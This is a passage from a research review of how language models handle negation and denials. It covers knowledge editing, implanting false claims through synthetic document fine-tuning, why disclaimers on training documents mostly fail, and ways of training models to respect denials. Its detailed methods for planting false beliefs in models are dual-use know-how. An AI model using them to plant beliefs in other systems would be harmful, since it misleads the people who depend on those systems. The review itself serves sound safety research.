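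Other tests suggest that edits attach a word to a name more than they change the model's knowledge. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an edit that changed Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The model still answered "French" when the prompt referred to her through one of her films, and it said "English" only when the prompt contained her name.

The edited-in word can also appear in answers about other subjects. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used the editing method ROME to make a model place the Louvre in Rome. If a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They then tested this systematically by putting the edited sentence before a question about someone else, such as the native language of the philosopher Montesquieu. GPT-J,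 a model with 6 billion weights, preferred the right answer to the edited-in one 63% of the time before any edit, 40% after MEMIT edits and 33% after ROME edits.

### Plain and negated edits

Liu and colleagues tested nine recent methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets of facts, in batches of 100. They wrote every edit and every test question in both a plain and a negated form, and tried all four combinations. They counted how often the model produced the *edit target*, the word that the edit was meant to bring out, which is "English" in the example. Earlier studies had counted an edit as successful if the target became more likely than the old answer, even if the model didn't produce it.

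These are the results for MEMIT with Llama-3-8B on Multi-Counterfact, a large set of false claims that includes the one about Darrieux:

| Sentence used for the edit | Start of the test sentence | Should the model say "English"? | Edit target produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother language is English | Her mother language is | Yes | 98.2% |
| Her mother language is English | Her mother language is not | No | 69.4% |
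| Her mother language is not English | Her mother language is not | Yes | 97.8% |
| Her mother language is not English | Her mother language is | No | 81.5% |

The last row is the most relevant to training on denials. Before the edit, the model correctly gives Darrieux's mother tongue as French. The edit adds the true statement that it isn't English. A reader who understood that statement would still answer French. In about four out of five such cases, however, the edited model names the denied language, so the edit replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

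The other methods did much the same. Across all nine, the figure in the last row ranged from 75.6% to 86.4%.

The second row is weaker evidence against editing. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, an unedited Llama 3.1 8B repeated its original answer to a negated question 71% of the time on facts it had learned through ordinary training, almost the same as the 69.4% for edited facts. The models and questions differ, so the match may be partly coincidence, but much of this failure probably comes from how the model handles "not" in a question. Liu and colleagues did not report how often the unedited model made the same mistake with its own facts, which would have shown whether editing adds to the failure.

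That explanation doesn't work for the last row. The test sentence there contains no "not" for the model to overlook, so the error must come from the edit.

Liu and colleagues describe the differences between the four combinations as marginal, which is too strong. On Multi-Counterfact, a "not" in the test sentence lowered the rate by 29 points after a plain edit, and a "not" in the edit lowered it by 17 points when the test sentence was plain. The negation does have some effect, but far less than it should. The picture also varies between datasets, as these MEMIT results show:

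| Model and dataset | Plain edit, plain test | Plain edit, negated test | Negated edit, negated test | Negated edit, plain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Multi-Counterfact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| Llama, ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Llama, Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |
| Qwen, Multi-Counterfact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 84.9% | 74.4% |
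| Qwen, ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen, Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 43.6% | 39.4% |

Wiki-Counterfact is the exception. After a plain edit, Llama produced the target in only 6.2% of negated tests, probably because it often continued the sentence with some third word rather than because it understood "not". By the older measure, the target was still more likely than the old answer in 80.3% of the same tests. A model that had taken in both the edit and the "not" would have rated the old answer higher, since that is now something the subject's language, employer or birthplace is *not*. The edits themselves also worked less well on this dataset, and after negated edits the model still gave the denied answer in 43.6% of plain tests.

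Liu and colleagues explain the results by comparing editing to an *adversarial attack*, such as altering a picture of a panda so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier labels it a gibbon. Both procedures look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, whether or not the change makes sense. The comparison is plausible, but a simpler explanation is enough. The editor is set to produce "English" after a sentence about Darrieux, the edit acts on her name, and nothing in the procedure specifies when the model should *not* output "English".

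### Does the edited model believe the claim?

A model that produces "English" after Darrieux's name doesn't necessarily treat the claim as true. To check, Liu and colleagues turned each plain edit into a statement and asked the model to judge it true or false from its own knowledge. After MEMIT edits on Multi-Counterfact, Qwen produced the target 93.4% of the time but called the statement true only 37.3% of the time. For Llama, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%.

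The drop is a little exaggerated. Liu and colleagues reasonably left out the statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit, since the edit had changed nothing there. But they apparently kept those that went from true to false, which can only lower the score. The two percentages therefore describe slightly different sets of facts, though this is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as Qwen's. The drop is also not universal, since Llama scored about the same on both measures (65.4% and 65.8%) with AlphaEdit on Wiki-Counterfact.

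One would expect a gap like this if the edit had mainly stored an association, since a link between "Darrieux" and "English" doesn't directly raise the probability of the word "true".

Liu and colleagues did not run the true-or-false test after negated edits, so the 81.5% may overstate how often the model came to believe the denied claim. If only 37% of successful plain edits led Qwen to call a statement true, negated edits would probably do so less often. A model could then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" and still reject the same claim when asked about it, so the measured belief rate could depend heavily on which test is used.

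Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, found a similar split in a small model (83 million weights) whose entire training data they controlled. The data was 204 million tokens of artificial sentences about people and places, some containing "not" or ending in "is true" or "is false". The model memorised over 90% of the facts. When they edited in a new fact, it learned that sentence every time, but often did not assign a high probability to the same sentence followed by "is true".

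Hase and colleagues also checked whether the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 1, as they should. The average error was 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after, so the model already handled negation poorly and the edits barely changed that. It had learned to reproduce negated sentences without connecting them to their positive versions, much like the small BERT model that Kassner and Schütze trained. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better.

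### Negated facts as a remedy

Editing might also make a model better at handling negation. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tried this with AlphaEdit in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*. AlphaEdit resembles MEMIT but restricts Δ to changes that barely affect a large set of existing facts, in this case 100,000 from Wikipedia. This means Δk must be close to zero for the subjects of all those facts.

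They first measured how well models spot false statements that contain a "not". They took question-and-answer pairs, dialogues, summaries and short biographies from existing tests, and had GPT-4o add one "not" to each text, making true texts false and false texts true. For example, "The Messenger starred Michael Sheen" is false, and becomes true with "did not star". On the question-and-answer pairs, Llama-3-8B judged 77% of the original texts correctly but only 55% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. The models tended to call any negated text false.

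Seo and colleagues then edited Llama-3-8B with either a set of 1,000 negated statements from the dataset Meng and colleagues built for ROME or a set of up to 1,000 negated facts from the background material of each test. The first set slightly improved the model's judgement of negated texts and did little damage to its judgement of plain ones, though its scores on the plain biographies fell. Neither set closed the gap between plain and negated text. Seo and colleagues left out ROME and MEMIT because both did much more damage to the model's handling of plain text.

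This experiment can't show whether editing stores a denial, because its negated facts kept the meaning of the originals. Seo and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve that meaning, which produced sentences such as "Teen drama does not exclude A Walk to Remember". A model that links teen drama to that film and ignores "does not exclude" has still stored the right fact. The tests also mainly measured reading, because they asked whether a text in the prompt was accurate and most of them supplied the relevant facts alongside it. The slight gains, which fell short of fixing the problem, are therefore weak evidence either way about whether editing can help with negation.

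### Does this apply to learning from text?

Like ordinary training, editing raises the probability of the denied word after a negated phrase but does not specifically lower it after an affirmative one. In other respects, editing is much worse than ordinary training at preserving the negation.

A model trained on "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" learns to write the "not", so it may well complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "not English", which is correct. In an edit, the "not" is part of the prompt and only "English" is the target. The edit doesn't train the model to produce the "not", so it's less surprising that the model leaves it out.

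An edit of the kind described here acts at the subject's name, before "not" appears, whereas training can change how a model processes every token, including those after "not". In the two-feature example from the last section, training on denials alone raised the general link, b, and the link that depends on "not", c, by equal amounts. An edit at the name is closer to raising b alone. The 81.5% is therefore better read as a worst case than as an estimate of what fine-tuning on denials would do.

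Fine-tuning experiments support part of the comparison. The models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on plain facts largely ignored a "not" in the test sentence, which resembles the result for models edited with plain facts and tested on negated sentences. The closest evidence on training with denials and testing with plain questions is the "is" and "is not" experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, where the negation did affect the answers to direct questions.

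Fine-tuning on isolated sentences causes a different kind of damage, to the model's answers about similar subjects. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on a single false fact, the model preferred the right answer on only 10% of questions about similar subjects, compared with 79% after a ROME edit. Limiting the size of the weight changes also raised this to 79%, but the model then often failed to give the new answer to reworded questions. Neither trial used whole documents, which can state a claim in many ways and surround it with related facts. *Believe It or Not* treats editing as a separate method from fine-tuning on synthetic documents, partly because a one-sentence edit cannot convey a claim with several parts.

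These edits also don't show how models store the facts they learn in training. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that knowing where tracing finds a fact is very little help in predicting where an edit will succeed. An edit can override a fact at a point other than where it is stored, so when an edited model loses a "not", that doesn't establish that models drop the "not" when they learn denials in training.

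Denials pose a further problem for editing. An edit needs a single target answer, which a denial usually doesn't supply. Hase and colleagues give the example of a British prime minister who no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. That fact alone doesn't determine which address the model should give instead. When the truth is known, a developer can avoid the problem by editing in the affirmative fact, such as "French" for Darrieux or "Aria keeps its logs" for the invented assistant Aria.

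## Does a warning that a document is false stop a model from believing it?

A document, unlike a one-sentence edit, has room for a disclaimer warning readers not to believe the rest. If such warnings worked in training, developers could leave hoaxes, fiction and records of misbehaviour in the training data and label them. In the two studies that tested this directly, the labels mostly failed, and the models came to answer as though the labelled claims were true.

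### Implanting a false fact

The larger study, *Believe It or Not* by Slocum, Minder and colleagues, used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It sorted 24 claims into four classes by how much of the model's existing knowledge they contradicted.

| Class | Example of an implanted claim | What the model knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing, since its training data ends earlier |
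| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | News reports that he joined |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical facts that tell against the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic physics |

For each claim, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. Another model used the description to propose kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote and revised the documents. This gave them 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80 per claim. They fine-tuned Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages made it less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

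A model can produce a claim without treating it as true, as the editing experiments showed, so the researchers ran three kinds of test:

- *Generality* means that the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. One claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness* means that the claim survives a challenge. They told the model that it had just trained on something false and should rely on common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.
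- *Internal representation* concerns the model's internal states. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate true statements from false ones by those states, then checked how the probes classified the implanted claims.

Llama did well on most of these tests, except with the egregious claims. It acted on the implanted claims and defended them in debate, and the probes mostly classified them as true. Its belief in inverse-cube gravity was less consistent. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text. In a separate test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes to catch implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of them, but missed every claim from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

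A model's belief in a false claim before training predicted much of its belief afterwards. Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions before training and measured the probability it placed on the answer that matched the false claim. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief (r² near 0.6). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief less well. By this standard, a claim about the invented assistant Aria should be easy to implant, because the model knows nothing that contradicts it.

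### Putting the warning at the top

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the method would still work on a model that could tell the documents were false. They added warnings to the training documents, in several versions, to make the falsehood as easy as possible to recognize.

| What they added | Where | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence stating that the document is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Top of every document | Lower for egregious claims only |
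| The same sentence, plus a summary of the story that points out which parts are false | Top of every document | Lower for egregious claims only |
| A statement that the document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Top of every document | Lower for egregious claims only |
| A statement that the information is false | Start of the user's message or of the assistant's reply, in synthetic chats | Lower for egregious claims only, and slightly more so in the user's message |
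| A summary of the false story, with an instruction to pretend that it is true | Top of every document | Prevented entirely for egregious claims, partly lower for others |
| A summary of the false story, with an instruction to pretend that it is true | System prompt of every synthetic chat | Prevented entirely in every class |

When the researchers showed Llama the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised that the contents were false. So the failure occurred in training. The researchers suggest that the model either doesn't apply this ability while it trains, or recognises the documents as false and absorbs their claims anyway.

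Other results from the same study also suggest that recognising a fake document does little to stop a model from learning from it. The original Llama rated most of the synthetic documents as highly artificial even without a warning, often nearly as artificial as those with one, but it still learned from them. Training it first on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method made no difference. It also didn't matter whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

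Part of the training effect in Llama seems unrelated to truth. Without the web pages and other safeguards, the fine-tuned models sometimes named the implanted claim when asked what *false* information they had recently trained on, and did so about as often when asked what *true* information they had trained on. Slocum and colleagues conclude that training had made the topic more prominent in the model, whatever its truth value. This is what one would expect if training had strengthened an association.

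The warnings may have had an effect on plausible claims that the table doesn't show, because 40,000 documents may be enough to hide it. Without warnings, belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and at 10,000 it was already high for subtle claims and those from before the cutoff, at least on direct questions. Suppose a warning cancelled three-quarters of what each document taught. Then 40,000 documents with warnings would work like 10,000 without them, and the model would still believe the plausible claims. Belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents, so the same loss would lower belief in those claims. The researchers found this pattern, but they don't report a run with only a few thousand documents with warnings, which would test this explanation.

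### Asking the model to pretend

Only the instruction to pretend, placed in a chat's system prompt, prevented belief in every class. When the researchers removed that prompt before testing, the model answered as though it had never trained on the claims. They suspect that the instruction put the model into a role, and that training changed how it plays the role but not its ordinary answers.

The loss suggests another explanation. The system prompt already contained the whole false story, so Llama could largely predict the assistant's replies by following the prompt. Training changes a model little when it already predicts the text well. A summary at the top of a document also makes the rest more predictable, but less so, because models have not learned to treat a document's first paragraph as an instruction. This could be why the same instruction worked only partly in documents.

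Some evidence comes from an experiment without warnings. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained models on documents about thousands of invented facts, each document preceded by a prompt that stated its fact inside a tag. They wanted a model that believes whatever the tag contains and is otherwise unchanged. When they left out the tag at test time, belief stayed at the untrained model's level only at the lowest learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. So stating a claim in the prompt can keep it from spreading into the model's other answers, but this may fail under stronger training. The training mix also included ordinary conversations with no tag, which probably helped.

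Even the fully successful version does not show that the model learned from the chats that the claims were false. The tests asked about things such as baking temperatures, where Llama already knew the right answer, so a model that had learned nothing from the chats would have done just as well. This is good enough for developers who only want to keep a false claim out of a model, but no use to those who want the model to learn that a particular story is a hoax.

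### A test on invented people

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, provides an independent check on a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Penman was developing a training method to make models retain such warnings, and needed to know how well they retained them without it. Penman calls the problem *negation neglect*, a term from Mayne and colleagues (2026).

Penman fine-tuned the model on plain documents and, separately, on the same documents with a strongly worded statement before and after the text saying that none of it had happened. Two of the four sets of material had about 10,000 documents each, one about the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and the other about an invented dentist in Portland. Penman mixed each of these with an equal amount of unrelated text and trained for 656 steps. The other two sets covered 24 invented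 novelists and 50 invented entities from different fields. For each novelist or entity, Penman trained the model separately for 20 steps on one paragraph and five paraphrases of it.

Another model then judged the answers to questions about the claims. These are the shares of answers that treated the content as false or fictional:

| Training material | Plain documents | Documents with warnings |
|---|---|---|
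| Ed Sheeran's Olympic win | 22% | 22% |
| The invented dentist | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 invented entities | 7% | 12% |

If the warnings had worked, the right-hand column would be close to 100%. Only the last row improves, by 5 points. The dentist row gets worse, but its 30% has a margin of error of ±20 points, so this is weak evidence that warnings do harm.

Penman also tested the two long runs every five steps. Both versions of the model started close to the original model's neutral answers and gradually moved towards belief, and the warnings did little to slow this. This counts against the idea that warnings work but lose their effect when there are a huge number of documents. The short runs also count against it, although Penman trained those at ten times the learning rate.

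The low numbers in the table probably overstate how firmly the model believed the claims. Penman counted an answer as accepting a claim if it added details consistent with it, such as opening hours for the dentist's practice. Many models invent details about people who don't appear in their training data, and the table gives no figure for the untrained model. Some of the remaining answers may also have been incoherent, a category Penman counted separately.

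Sutradhar and Roger found a more general kind of damage in the same model. They asked it whether various things were real or fictional, then subtracted the average probability of "real" for invented things from the average for real ones. A gap of 1 would mean perfect discrimination. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning on a single false fact reduced the gap from 0.938 to 0.620. So training on many synthetic documents makes a model more likely to call invented things real in general, and some of Penman's low scores may reflect this. But this effect should change both columns about equally, so it doesn't explain why the warnings made so little difference.

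The two studies found different results for absurd claims. Warnings reduced Llama's belief in egregious claims such as inverse-cube gravity, but they did not reduce Qwen3-8B's belief in Sheeran's Olympic title, which is hardly more plausible. Llama is almost nine times the size of Qwen3-8B and may hold its existing knowledge more firmly. The claims also differ, because a sports result is an isolated event, while a new law of gravity conflicts with most of physics. Neither study varied model size and type of claim separately.

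Penman wonders whether warnings fail because they make up so few of a document's tokens, as the argument from the loss also predicted. For plausible claims, the longer preambles that Slocum and colleagues wrote helped no more than a single sentence, which suggests that length isn't all that matters. But even those preambles were followed by a full document written as though the claim were true.

### Supplying the truth as well

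A developer could correct a false claim as well as label it. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose making 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning data explicitly labelled falsehoods, each paired with a correction, so that the model learns to reject such claims. The failures described above are a reason to doubt that the labels would work, but those experiments did not pair each falsehood with a correction.

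The closest evidence comes from *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026). Tian and Rizoiu trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on a mix of true and false sentences about national capitals, without linking the true statements to the false ones. For each of eleven countries, the data contained 465 true statements and some false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They checked which capital each model rated as more likely.

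With 500 false statements per country, about as many as the true ones, both models preferred the false capital 54.5% of the time. With 1,000, a two-to-one majority, they preferred it every time, even though they had also learned the right capitals in pretraining. The models seem to have followed whichever statement was more frequent in the fine-tuning data. The text didn't mark the true sentences as corrections of the false ones, and a training set that did might work better.

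As with edited facts, the size of the effect depends on how the model is tested, and a direct question can make a false belief look much more thorough than it is. Tian and Rizoiu also devised a game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits its answers. They tested eight models, each trained on 1,000 false statements per country. On direct tests, these models chose the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements.

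The researchers also tested corrections on real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for fire offences of all kinds and had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained separate copies of a small model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 3 of 36 from those trained on the corrected versions and 1 of 36 from those trained on neutral text.

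This is encouraging, but it only shows that training on accurate text is better than training on false text, because no copy was trained on a false post together with its correction. The corrected posts did not teach the facts reliably. Models trained on them gave the wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as models trained on the false posts (17 of 36). They often gave the right kind of charge but made up the number of people, such as 14.

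A correction can also come in later training. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training on other text that left out the false statements about capitals, the false answers became more common. Training on the true statements fixed the models' direct answers, but sometimes not their results in the game. In one version, where the false statements had entirely replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but won the game 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% of the time after the same extra training.

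The corrected models had mostly lost the ability to answer the game's yes-or-no questions, and answered "true" about half the time regardless of the right answer. They had not kept the false belief, since they picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. When the original training had kept the true statements alongside the false ones, correction did far less harm, lowering accuracy in the game from 88.8% to 82.7%. These results come from three runs of one model with 1.5 billion weights, and the two versions differed in other ways too.

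### Retracted papers

When scientific journals retract a paper, they attach a notice, which is a kind of disclaimer. The paper usually remains available, and copies circulate without the notice. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases.

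When given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted, the models wrongly called only 28 retracted, so their rare positive answers did carry information about retraction. But the reasons they gave for correct answers were often wrong, and they may only have learned that a topic was notorious.

This result is less informative about disclaimers than the fine-tuning experiments, because the models' training data is unknown. It may have contained an article many times and its retraction notice once or never. The result does show what happens when the denial is in a different document from the claim, as it often is on the web. Even a model that interpreted every labelled document correctly would still learn false claims from the unlabelled copies.

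### Denials inside the sentence

In all of these fine-tuning experiments, the body of each document asserted the false claim, and any denial appeared outside the body. An in-sentence denial such as "Aria does not delete its logs" is a fairer test, because the text never makes the claim. There is very little direct evidence on what fine-tuning on such sentences does, and most of it is old or comes from small experiments. The most relevant results come from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who tested "is" and "is not" markers, and from Kassner and Schütze, who trained a small BERT model on artificial sentences. That model memorised denials but could not draw conclusions from them.

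A follow-up with BERT suggests that negation was a particular obstacle. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020), researchers trained BERT on artificial facts that obeyed simple rules, then tested whether it could complete unseen facts that followed from those rules. It got 98% right when the rule was that two relations are equivalent, or that a relation holds in both directions. When the rule was about negation and opposites, it got 21% right, although it had memorised almost all of its training facts. But when the researchers reduced the number of attributes in the data to 125, BERT applied the negation rule to new facts successfully. This may be because each attribute then appeared in more sentences, which gave the model more chances to learn how a word and its opposite behave. If so, a model may need to be trained on the same kind of denial about many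 subjects before it can use one.

The claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted offer a more hopeful hint that models can learn denials, since some of the claims were denials in substance. Dustin Johnson joined LIV Golf in 2022, but the synthetic documents described him turning it down. Some of the claims about events after the cutoff described a world where a surprising real event, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, had not happened. If models stored only associations, thousands of documents linking Johnson with LIV Golf should have strengthened the true belief that he joined. Yet claims of these two kinds were among the easiest to implant.

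This is far from a controlled test of negation. The researchers did not set out to study denials, and they did not compare these claims with affirmative ones of equal plausibility. The model already found some of these non-events likely, since the real events had been surprising. The documents also gave Johnson reasons for refusing and described what followed, so a model could learn that story without relying on any "not". These experiments provide the least evidence about bare denials, which rule something out without offering an alternative and are closer to the Aria case.

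## Can a model be trained to take denials at their word?

Written warnings mostly fail under ordinary fine-tuning, so several researchers have tried changing the training. Some taught models to read negation better, but that doesn't determine what a model learns from training on a denial. Others changed how much a model absorbs from text with a particular mark. Penman's method, which had the best results, uses no written denials.

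### Teaching models to read "not"

Ordinary training never marks any particular word as wrong. *Understanding by Understanding Not* uses training examples that mark one. Hand-written rules automatically negated sentences from Wikipedia, and a native speaker judged 94 of 100 results correct. Each example put the original sentence before the negated one, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___". An unlikelihood term then lowered the probability of "soul" in the blank.

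The original sentence has to come first because most sentences don't state general truths. A reader can't tell from "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River" alone that "improvements" is the wrong word. Without the first sentence, the method worked poorly. To keep BERT from losing what it had learned, the researchers mixed in an equal number of examples where the second sentence repeated the first, and trained the model to keep its old probabilities on those examples.

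BERT's average error on Kassner and Schütze's negated facts fell from 9% to 4%, and its error on the worst of four groups fell from 21% to 12%. Before this training, BERT completed both "iOS is developed by" and "iOS is not developed by" with "Apple". Afterwards it still gave "Apple" for the plain sentence but "Microsoft" for the negated one.

Rezaei and Blanco point out a weakness in this measure. Any word except the original answer counts as correct, so a model that answers at random whenever it sees "not" would score almost perfectly. In their own results, one kind of extra training cut the error of RoBERTa-large on one group of negated facts from 14.3% to 0.8%, but its accuracy on the plain versions also fell, from 15.5% to 3.7%, because it now rarely gave the original answer to either version. The 2021 result for BERT is more reliable, because accuracy on plain facts hardly changed.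 Even so, BERT's new top completion for "Charles Nodier did not die in" was "vain", which is good English but has nothing to do with where the French writer died.

The training also helped less on other tasks. When BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy on problems with added negation rose from 65% to 74% on one small set, but by less than two points on two larger ones. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on the larger sets made BERT forget what it had learned about negation.

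Rezaei and Blanco gave BERT and RoBERTa two other tasks. In *next-sentence polarity prediction*, the model reads one sentence and predicts whether the next contains a negation. After "The weather report showed sunny skies", the right answer is yes, because the text continues "But it didn't stay that way". In the other task, the model sees both sentences and judges whether the second follows the first. In half the examples it doesn't, because the researchers had added or removed a negation.

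The polarity task mostly teaches a model when writers are likely to deny something. The other task usually helped more. It gives the model a faulty version of a sentence marked as faulty, which ordinary pretraining lacks. Rezaei and Blanco tried having Llama 2 and GPT-4 write the faulty versions, but the models kept changing other words to preserve the original meaning, so Rezaei and Blanco used grammatical rules instead. They suspect that the models had learned to avoid contradicting facts.

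Tan and Blanco extended polarity prediction to 214 negation cues and also tried it on small Llama models. They sorted the cues into 167 words with negative affixes, such as "unable", 36 single words, such as "not", and 11 phrases, such as "no longer". Both studies tested their models on the Wikipedia questions by Ravichander and colleagues. The table gives accuracy before the extra training and after its most effective version.

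| Model | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Rezaei and Blanco | 48.5% | 51.9% |
| BERT-large | Tan and Blanco | 46.8% | 50.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | Rezaei and Blanco | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | Rezaei and Blanco | 64.9% | 68.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | Tan and Blanco | 54.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Tan and Blanco | 48.6% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Tan and Blanco | 58.9% | 59.6% |

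Always giving the most common answer scores 48%, and BERT-large and the smaller Llama barely beat that even after the training. The larger Llama's gain was not statistically significant.

Much of the largest gain, 14 points for RoBERTa-large, comes from a low starting score. Rezaei and Blanco measured the same model at 64.9% before any extra training. Tan and Blanco ran a control that gave models extra training on affirmative sentences only. This raised RoBERTa-large to 63.9%, so negation accounts for about four points of the gain. They conclude from the control that generic extra training doesn't help. That holds for the other three models on this test, whose scores fell, but not for RoBERTa-large.

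Some of the other gains are also less impressive than they first appear. On a test of choosing which of two documents answers a query, the smaller Llama improved from 43.1% to 51.3%, a relative gain of 19%, but random guessing would score 50%. The larger Llama made a more convincing gain, from 53.4% to 64.4%, on problems about what a negation in a sentence applies to.

Training on affixes helped most on the Wikipedia questions, even when each type of cue was limited to six words or phrases with equal numbers of examples. Tan and Blanco suggest that models already handle "not" and "never" fairly well and have more to learn from words like "unable".

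All of these gains, like those from Yoon and colleagues' method, are in how models handle denials in the prompt, so they don't show what a model would learn from training on documents that deny something.

The unlikelihood method could be adapted to Aria, the invented assistant, but it would have to be reversed. The denial would come first, and the model would be penalized for predicting "delete" in the plain sentence "Aria does ___ its logs". To change the model's answers when the denial is absent, the developer would eventually have to remove the denial from the training examples too, and that version of the method worked poorly in 2021.

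### Learning which sources to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a language model learns, as people do, to believe less of what it reads in unreliable sources. They used random strings as tags to mark definitions as true or false. The experiment used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and 4,000 famous people. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias.

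In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions for 1,000 people carried the reliable tag and agreed with the training answers, while definitions for another 1,000 carried the unreliable tag and named the wrong person. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new people. About 320 carried the reliable tag, 320 the unreliable tag and 320 a tag the model had never seen.

When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model had absorbed less from the definitions with the unreliable tag, though it still learned something from them. The difference was small on questions about a person's life and larger on direct questions like "What is the name of xyz?". The researchers ran the experiment 20 times with new tags, aliases and groupings, so the effect doesn't depend on any particular string. It also appeared in Llama 2 and two other language models, and more weakly in a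 tiny model trained from scratch.

The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model memorised both kinds of definition equally well, but one kind affected its other answers more. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the model picked up a way of learning from text that nobody had trained it to use.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the *gradient*, the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on a given text fastest. After the first stage, the gradient for a new definition was more closely aligned with the gradients for questions about that person when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. Training on a definition with the reliable tag therefore also improved the answers to the questions. This fits the results, but the researchers don't claim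 to know what produces the alignment.

The model's distrust may also be less useful than it sounds. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal states as it answered a question, which tag had introduced the alias, but the classifier failed. The model therefore doesn't seem to record that a definition came from an unreliable source. It learns less from such definitions, which isn't enough for a developer who wants it to recognize a story as a hoax.

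A model that learns to trust a reliable source could also learn that source's occasional mistakes more thoroughly. When the tags correctly indicated whether a definition was true only half the time, the model ignored them. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag better than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the wrong ones.

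On direct questions about names, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. If it had learned to trust one tag and distrust the other, its results with the new tag should have fallen somewhere between the two. The researchers have no explanation. When they combined both stages into a single round of training, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, so the order of training seems to matter. The two-stage result shows that the model learns less with an unreliable tag than with a reliable one, but it doesn't show that the model learns more with a reliable tag than with one that has no history.

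*Believe It or Not* found that it didn't matter which institutions a document cited, which seems to disagree with this work. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered Llama's belief, but only on some tests. It also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent expertise may not be the cause. Stating the claim clearly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered much more.

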